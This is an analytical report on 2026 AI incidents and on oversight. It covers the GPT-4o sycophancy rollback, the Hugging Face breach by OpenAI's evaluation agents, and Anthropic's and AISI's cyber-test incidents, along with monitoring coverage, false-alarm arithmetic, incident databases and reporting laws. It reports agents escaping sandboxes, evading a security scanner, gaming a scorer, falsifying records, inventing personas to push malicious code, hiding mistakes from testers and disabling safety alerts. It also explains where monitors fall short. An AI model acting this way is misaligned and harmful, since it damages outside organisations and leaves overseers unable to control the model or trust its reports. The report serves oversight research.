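The range of tests does not seem to have shrunk. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapters on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model fill about 50 pages. They include outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and a deployment simulation based on employees' use of Codex. OpenAI probably would not have included all this if it were cutting its testing to the minimum.

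The weakest documented oversight was inside the companies. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that internal models often have not gone through much safety testing, and that published evaluations may not represent how developers use them. He did not tie this to a specific case, but *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards in the tests that led to break-ins at other organisations. The gap that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring was also internal. Neither finding proves that oversight had declined, since it may have been just as weak a year earlier, when the models could do less damage. The same weak supervision becomes more dangerous as agents become more capable, even at a company that releases nothing.

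In September OpenAI said that it was publishing reports of worrying behaviour less often than it would like, and it introduced a faster process, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. The records show that releases have become faster, more clearly at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and that disclosure is incomplete. They do not show that oversight has declined generally, and several checks at OpenAI became stricter after July 2026. OpenAI tightened them in response to incidents, which suggests that the earlier checks were too weak for the models they covered.

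## Case reports of systems acting outside their authority

OpenAI had changed its release process after an incident once before. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. This is the clearest example of a public release that passed its tests and then failed in use, although no agent exceeded its permissions. Most of the incidents reported in 2026 happened during testing or inside the company that developed the system.

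### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each check had indicated before the launch:

- Automated tests, particularly those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- A small number of ChatGPT users tried the update and seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch thought that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

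None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few testers. It relied on the numbers and later said this was the wrong decision.

The user trial missed the problem even though it took place in live use, with real people asking the model about whatever they liked. Artificial test conditions therefore can't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI's measures in such trials included how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The update had also added those clicks to the rewards used in training, and OpenAI believes that they can favour agreeable answers. A model that had learned to flatter people for approval would then do well in the trial because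 of its flattery.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Testing each change separately would not have revealed the combined effect, so the case is evidence against the view that small updates are easier to test.

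*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. Someone who really had an eating disorder could have received the same reply. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. The recovery was fast because the fault was common, users could see it, and the old version still existed. OpenAI then added sycophancy to its launch tests and decided that faults in behaviour could block a release.

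### A long-running model in internal use

The model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use in 2026 was built to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Its persistence also led it to keep looking for a way past obstacles that earlier models had stopped at.

In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had an AI model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which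 another company was evaluating at the time.

Little harm came of this, since the result was an improvement to a training method. But other participants had already read it, and OpenAI could not undo that by closing the submission. The same would have been true if the model had published a customer's private data this way.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it found a way around the scanner. It stated this as its purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI observed that each step in a long session can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved.

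Before restoring access, OpenAI added monitoring of whole sessions and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it could run, but someone rating what it could have done might have judged it more serious. The replay used situations OpenAI already knew about, so it is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

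OpenAI presents the case as a success for gradual deployment, because a small group of employees found the problem before any customer had access. The case is also direct evidence of an evaluation gap. OpenAI does not report switching off any safeguards, and nobody had asked the model to attack anything.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were being evaluated on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the instructions and automated reviewer that accompany OpenAI's products.

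METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents to a research model trained for persistence, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI first called the research model "pre-release", in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A month later, it described the model as a prototype it had never intended to release.

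The agents should have been isolated from the internet and from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, and that about 700 later took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI checked its records and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with each other.

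OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. They had already discovered how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI hadn't included any such check. According to METR, the agents attacked another company to get past the supposed check, when they could have had a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

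In early press coverage, Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later reading of the agents' reasoning supports Carreira's remark but not Fortune's claim that the AI was unaware. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

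There had been several warnings, which OpenAI's technical report lists:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the shared service made it crash. The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it.
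- On 7 July, after repairs, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents were communicating again by the following day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice some signs and to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. People saw something they did not expect, repaired the part they understood and carried on, as happened with the damage to the space shuttle's O-rings.

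Hugging Face noticed the attack first, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained control of part of the company's own research systems. While investigating, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably looking at the same attack, which had begun nine days earlier.

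The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, but found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Its investigators had trouble using commercial AI models to analyse the attack because the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. They instead ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own computers.

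It is unclear how much human intervention contributed to ending the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR does not know why. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. It is therefore unknown what the coordinators would have done with more time.

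METR's account also has limits. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI, and almost all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, how the behaviour arose in training, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. About 7% of the agents' transcripts contained falsified records of actions. METR found only small experiments in falsification, meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

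### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records for similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic had searched more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in each incident a Claude model reached the internet from an outside company's test environment, or while interacting with it, and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

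The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to discover them. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* adds that two of the three organisations had not noticed. Those two breaches might have gone undiscovered without a competitor's announcement.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but it had not meant to give the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration in the outside environment. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations and notified the organisations. When it was ready to resume them at the end of August, it was still planning an independent review with METR, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, so its account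 of the causes had not yet been independently checked.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a comparable incident between 25 and 28 July 2026, but it had opened the internet connection on purpose. It did this, and switched off the developers' cyber filters, to measure what a capable attacker could achieve with the models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

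| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects, and it warned that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the actions from succeeding.

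In the table, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine runs (21%), and the other five models took none. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence that Mythos 5 is much more likely to act this way than nine independent runs would be. The other models' results are also weak evidence, since 44 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%, even if the runs were independent.

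AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

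### Answers to the same questions

| | GPT-4o update | Long-running model | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Public use | Internal use and evaluation | Test | Tests | Test |
| Safeguards off | None reported | None reported | Cyber filters, product instructions, automated reviewer | Cyber safeguards | Cyber filters |
| Earlier evaluation | Good test and trial results; some experts uneasy | Had not captured these failures | Warnings from late May onwards | Audits had not revealed misalignment this severe | Internet access judged acceptable for earlier models |
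| Who noticed, and when | Users and OpenAI, within three days | OpenAI; time not stated | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI made the link after nine | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest | AISI, after three days |
| Harm | Flattery and some dangerous encouragement | Unauthorised publication | Stolen credentials, code and data; systems rebuilt | Unauthorised access to three organisations | None found beyond limited effects |
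| Control regained | Yes, by restoring the old version | Yes, by pausing access | Yes, by locking out agents and shutting down the model | Yes, by suspending tests | Yes, within about an hour of the alert |

The two cases in which no safeguards were reported to be switched off best fit the worry that a model can pass its evaluations and still be dangerous in use. In each, the developer tested a model, gave people access to it and then discovered a fault that the tests had missed. The three cyber incidents happened during evaluations. They show that a test can itself be dangerous if a capable model can act on the world outside it, but they are not evidence that a model passed its tests and then harmed the public.

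### The dispute over misconfiguration

One interpretation is that the cyber incidents were badly set-up tests and had little to do with rogue AI. Testers gave models the goal of breaking into software, removed the safeguards and left a way out of the test environment. In *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Valverde (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner and said the models had not deliberately tried to escape. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) described the same disclosure more dramatically, writing that the models "broke out" of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

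OpenAI has the best evidence for the milder interpretation. After the breach, it built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software of its coding product could cut that rate by more than 99%. OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer on records from the breach and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. METR thought the cyber filters would probably have blocked many of them, but did not investigate this.

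These results make it much less likely that an ordinary customer's agent would have done the same, but they don't rule it out. OpenAI tested its reviewer on an attack it had already studied, and a new attack might look different. A hundredfold reduction in how often agents misbehave may also reduce the chance of a breach by less than a hundredfold. It would still leave seven of the roughly 700 attackers. In METR's account, just two agents found the credentials, the first way into Hugging Face's data, and the first way to run code on its servers, and the others joined after reading about what they had found. A much smaller group would have had fewer chances to make those discoveries, but it might not have needed many.

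The competing interpretation is that the wrong assumptions about the test environment are themselves the evaluation gap. Anthropic believed its models could not reach the internet, OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, and AISI assumed that models with alignment training did not need to be told to leave real people alone. All three employ specialists in this kind of risk. A customer who connects an agent to a company's systems will probably know less about the agent's limits and make similar mistakes with permissions.

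"Misconfiguration" also describes only some of what happened. It fits Anthropic's incidents best, since an error gave the models internet access. OpenAI's agents had to defeat controls through previously unknown flaws. AISI's connection worked as intended. Some of its agents had instructions that wrongly made the challenge seem unsolvable within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

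An open connection makes it possible for a model to misbehave but doesn't explain why it does. To find out why, OpenAI examined the research model's training and found cases of reward hacking. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. Anthropic's researchers deliberately produced similar behavior by training a model on tasks where it could cheat. Repairing the test environment would not remove such a tendency. The long-running model that published its results on GitHub is further evidence that models can go around restrictions even when they haven't been given a hacking task.

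The incidents do not look like advertising, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the models were. In July, Hugging Face detected the attack and went to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

The incidents are weak evidence of how a released product will behave with its safeguards on, and OpenAI's later experiments are more informative about that. They are much stronger evidence that developers can be wrong about what a new model can reach and what it will do. That is a serious problem for any safety argument that relies on containment, including the argument that it is safe to test a dangerous model because the test is isolated.

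### Cases without a denominator

A list of incidents cannot show how often they happen. Even where the number of runs is known, the rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic had three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. AISI had incidents in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, a rate almost 4,000 times as high. The models AISI tested were not necessarily 4,000 times more dangerous, because all of AISI's runs had internet access, while many of Anthropic's probably did not. If only 300 of Anthropic's runs had a route to the internet, the rate among those would have been one in 100.

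The same problem arises within the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, about 3.5% took part in the attack. But METR found that over 90% joined in among 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the message board when the attack began. The 3.5% figure is closer to the chance that an agent would find the message board and then join the attack, while the 90% figure is closer to the chance that an agent already working with the others would join. Neither is an estimate for an agent working alone for a customer.

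Public cases are also a selected sample. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that revealed Anthropic's incidents, so a developer that reports none may not have searched, and the known cases may be an undercount. But companies rarely publish accounts of sessions in which an agent met a restriction and stopped, and news coverage favours the most alarming cases, so readers who know only the reports may overestimate the risk per session.

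The reports also do not establish what would have happened under other conditions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months. In its six days at OpenAI, it reconstructed much of what the agents did but did not have time to answer those questions.

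### Why none was a lasting loss of control

How many of these cases count as loss of control depends on the definition. *The Missing Boundary* sets no threshold of harm in its definition, and the agents' cases generally meet it. The Hugging Face breach also comes close to meeting Carlucci and colleagues' definition, because nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents in time to prevent serious harm to another company.

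None of the cases meets the stricter definitions of loss of control, under which people cannot regain control or can do so only at extreme cost. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. The agents ran on computers that the developer or tester could switch off, so stopping them was easy once someone knew what was happening. The agents' goals were also limited. In METR's cases, they were trying to get a passing score on a test, and in AISI's, they were trying to finish a challenge. An agent with such a goal may do a lot of damage while pursuing it, but it has less reason to resist being switched off afterwards than one whose goal depends on continuing to run.

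OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models behind the breach, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Stopping an agent also did not remove what it had stored. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the attackers out, agents from a different OpenAI model found materials left by the earlier attackers and used them to regain administrator control of the shared service.

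## Monitoring and incident reports after release

OpenAI could stop the last version of its research model only after somebody noticed that it was still running. Problems are harder to notice in a released model, because millions of people use it for work that the developer did not choose. Developers look for faults in that work using automated monitors and user reactions. Outsiders count the cases that reach social media and the news.

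### How developers watch models at work

No company has enough staff to read every session, so another AI model reads them first. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 reviews tens of millions of interactions with the coding agents that OpenAI's employees use. The technology news site IT Brief UK reports that the monitor normally has the whole record, including the agent's written reasoning and the commands it ran, and that people see only the interactions it flags. Reviewers therefore never see the kinds of fault that the monitor doesn't recognise.

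OpenAI runs a similar system for companies that build agents on its models. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The check runs alongside the agent and can stop a conversation, but the agent may already have completed the action by then, and stopping does not undo it.

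OpenAI plans to check its internal agents' high-risk actions before they run, according to Blockchain News. This would help most with irreversible mistakes, but the agent would have to wait for each check. If each check took two seconds, a session with 500 risky actions would take about 17 minutes longer. Monitoring already requires 20% extra computing during development, according to eWeek.

Users' reactions are another source of evidence. OpenAI has models search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's tone turns negative, then judge whether something ChatGPT did might explain it. OpenAI found that these conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The method can find faults nobody had thought to look for. It is much less likely to find faults that users enjoy, such as the flattery in the withdrawn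 GPT-4o update, or actions that an agent takes without the user's knowledge.

OpenAI points out that when safeguards block an agent, researchers learn less about how it would have acted without them. A drop in completed misconduct may therefore mean only that the safeguards are working.

### Which settings the monitoring covers

OpenAI's coverage varies with how people reach the model.

| Setting | Coverage |
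|---|---|
| Employees' coding agents | Over 99.9% of traffic |
| Customers' agents on the newer interface, where OpenAI can link successive requests | Reviewed; the monitor can stop the conversation |
| Customers' agents on the newer interface, where it cannot link them | Reviewed; customers can receive alerts, but nothing stops automatically |
| Customers' agents on the older Chat Completions interface | Outside this monitor, though other safety checks apply |
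| ChatGPT conversations | Searched for souring tone only if the user's settings allow it |

A customer may keep an old interface to avoid rewriting a working program, which leaves the customer's agent without this monitor. Customers who receive alerts may learn little from them, because the stated reason can be blank. OpenAI also warns that the alerts are not a complete history.

The gap in internal coverage is small, but 0.1% of 20 million interactions would still be 20,000. According to IT Brief UK, the uncovered traffic comes mainly from bespoke or local setups. Employees who build their own setups may well be doing unusual work, so the absence of problems in monitored traffic is weak evidence about them.

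Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it privately. The developer cannot monitor those copies or recall them. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers are combining agent software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. When attackers use a reseller, the developer may still receive the requests, but it may not know who is sending them.

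Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Monitoring of OpenAI's own coding agents probably falls short less in coverage than in recognising warning signs and acting on them. Before the Hugging Face breach, staff received several alerts but misjudged their importance.

### Why most alerts are false

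Suppose customers run 10 million sessions in a day and a serious fault occurs in 1 of every 100,000. There are then 100 faults. A monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions:

- real alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- share of alerts that are real: 95 / 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

The monitor classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly, but about 99% of its alerts are false. Harmless sessions outnumber faulty ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

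If each alert takes ten minutes to review, a day's alerts take almost 1,700 hours, which would require about 280 reviewers working six hours each. Each reviewer would handle 36 alerts a day and see a real fault about once every three days. Reviewers are likely to become inattentive, as are people who approve an agent's requests.

As the model gets safer, real faults become harder to find among the false alarms. If faults become ten times rarer, reviewers have to find about ten real cases among the same 10,000 false ones.

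A second check can remove most of the work for human reviewers. Suppose a slower and more capable model rereads only the flagged sessions and passes on 95% of the real faults. The table shows what reaches the reviewers if it also passes on 1% or 10% of the false alarms.

| Checks before human review | Real faults | False alarms | Share real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,683 hours |
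| Second check keeps 1% of false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% | 32 hours |
| Second check keeps 10% of false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 182 hours |

With the better of the two second checks, six reviewers could do the work of 280, and nearly half of the alerts would be real, but the system would miss about ten faults a day instead of five. The last row may be closer to practice, because the second check only gets sessions that the first check already got wrong.

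Even the first monitor is much better than none. Reviewers would find one fault in every 100,000 sessions if they picked sessions at random, but they find one in about every 106 alerts. The developer can also stop every flagged session automatically, which interrupts only one harmless session in 1,000. An interruption does little harm if the user can simply start again, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could itself cause damage.

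The calculation assumes that the monitor catches 95% of faults. A developer can measure that rate only on faults it already knows about, and the monitor may catch a far smaller share of new kinds. OpenAI tells customers that its monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions.

### OpenAI's misalignment reports

Monitoring informs outsiders only if the company publishes what it finds. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and it promised a framework for reporting misaligned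 behaviour.

OpenAI introduced the framework later that month with six cases, which Engadget summarised. They included:

- **Unauthorised access:** a model found an exposed key to another service and used it without permission.
- **Invented evidence:** the same model still couldn't find the earnings figures it wanted, so it made them up. Another agent needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its own answer and cited that.
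- **Concealment:** during training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions for later versions of itself on hiding mistakes from testers.
- **Unsanctioned communication:** agents used an internal code repository as a message board and exchanged files through public hosting sites.

In October OpenAI also disclosed that agents on two internal coding tasks had weakened or switched off alerts meant to flag their own misbehaviour, and it could not yet satisfactorily explain why, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). A November report described an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection. If so, a safety measure produced a new fault, and tests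 of prompt injection alone would probably not have revealed it.

OpenAI's reports are valuable because outsiders can examine the evidence and dispute the company's interpretation. They can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur, since OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and most of them come from training, testing or internal work. Anthropic published a comparable account on 9 October. According to the Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, several of Anthropic's cases arose during regular use of agents and had minimal effects outside the company.

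### Counting incidents from users' posts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for cases that companies had not chosen to publish. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for reports of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. They worked in four steps:

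1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI and something alarming, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the posts and their screenshots and scored each out of nine. A five required clear evidence and a mundane explanation that was less plausible than scheming. 895 posts reached it.
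4. They merged reports of the same event and removed experiments, leaving 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly five, one scored eight and none scored nine. Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, although a few users permanently lost data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found models in ordinary use that wrongly reasoned they were in a test and adjusted their answers. A model that makes this mistake could behave in real work in ways its developer doesn't expect.

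False alarms could inflate this count too. If the scoring model wrongly accepted only one irrelevant post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 would be false. The researchers found good agreement between its scores and those of two human experts, but they compared only 52 posts, far too few to detect an error rate that low. Screenshots can also be faked, and the researchers acknowledge that some reports may not be authentic.

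### More incidents, more use or more reporting

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI along with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More discussion of AI therefore doesn't explain the whole rise in incidents. A constant rate of false alarms doesn't either, because false alarms would have grown only as fast as the posts.

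Let *U* be the number of sessions in which people use agents, *r* the chance of an incident in each, and *q* the chance that somebody notices an incident and posts convincing evidence. The expected count is

*N* = *U* × *r* × *q*

If *U* tripled over the period and *q* rose by about 60%, *N* would grow 4.9-fold without any change in *r*. If *U* only doubled and *q* stayed the same, the models would have become about two and a half times as likely to misbehave. The comparison with other posts does not show which is closer to the truth, because people may have moved from chatbots to agents without posting much more about AI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that greater use of agents or better reporting could explain some of the rise.

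All three quantities matter, but they call for different responses. A rise in *r* would suggest that newer models are less safe. A rise in *U* would mean more total harm from models that are no worse than before, and a rise in *q* would mean only that the public knows more.

The centre has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it announced that it had recorded over 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the total for the year had passed 1,600.

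The July figure is less striking when compared with the earlier study, which found 319 incidents in the month to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the count fell by about half between March and June and then recovered. That pattern fits swings in reporting at least as well as it fits steadily worsening models. The Hugging Face breach, also in July, may have made people more likely to look for misbehaviour and post about it.

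The observatory believes it undercounts incidents, because somebody has to notice an incident, recognise its importance and report it on X. Most of the people who reported incidents this year were software developers. An accountant whose agent invents a figure may never find out. The undercount makes the total a poor guide to how many incidents occur, but it would distort the trend only if the share of incidents missed changed over time.

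### Counting incidents from the news

Older databases rely mainly on journalists. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, added 148 entries between May and July 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) puts 11 of them in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Even this group mixes different problems, such as the Hugging Face breach and criminals' use of AI to build phishing sites.

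Atherton warns that the numbers do not measure how often harm occurs. For example, the batch includes a cluster from Kosovo because he worked backwards through the local press there. Incidents can also enter the database long after they happen. In one of the 11, an agent tried in February to delete a user's emails despite orders to stop, but the incident did not appear in the database until at least May.

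What a database counts as one incident can greatly change its total. The Hugging Face breach is one entry, although about 700 agents took part. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that recorded news of the observatory's 300 July cases as a single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The monitor holds about 18,700 incidents and hazards, and the OECD notes that they have fallen as a share of all news about AI. A large increase in stories about investment or new products would also lower that share, so the decline does not show that AI has become safer.

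MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports, and a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Even a perfect classifier could not fill the gaps in the news coverage that the reports come from.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agents' misconduct, has a different bias. Of the 24 cases it takes from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may misbehave more often, but the company may also describe more of what it finds. Ranking developers by these numbers would penalise the one that disclosed most.

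### Legal duties to report

Laws could fill some of these gaps by requiring reports. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
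| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Publication | No public register of reports | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 | Annual reports by the office |

The European deadlines run from the moment a developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Act still requires companies that have not signed the code, such as Meta, to report without undue delay.

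SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to provoke this do not count.

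New York's final text largely follows California's definitions.

These thresholds exclude many of the cases people could learn most from. The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe, so California would have required a report only if the deception clause applied. Under the European code, the incident looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so the initial report would have been due by 25 July. But most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it is less clear how far the European duties apply to a model that is not on the market.

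The deadlines are also better suited to investigating an accident than to stopping one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that an emergency response may need information within hours or even minutes, and a deadline measured in days is too slow for that. Their own method can be faster, but only if somebody posts about the problem.

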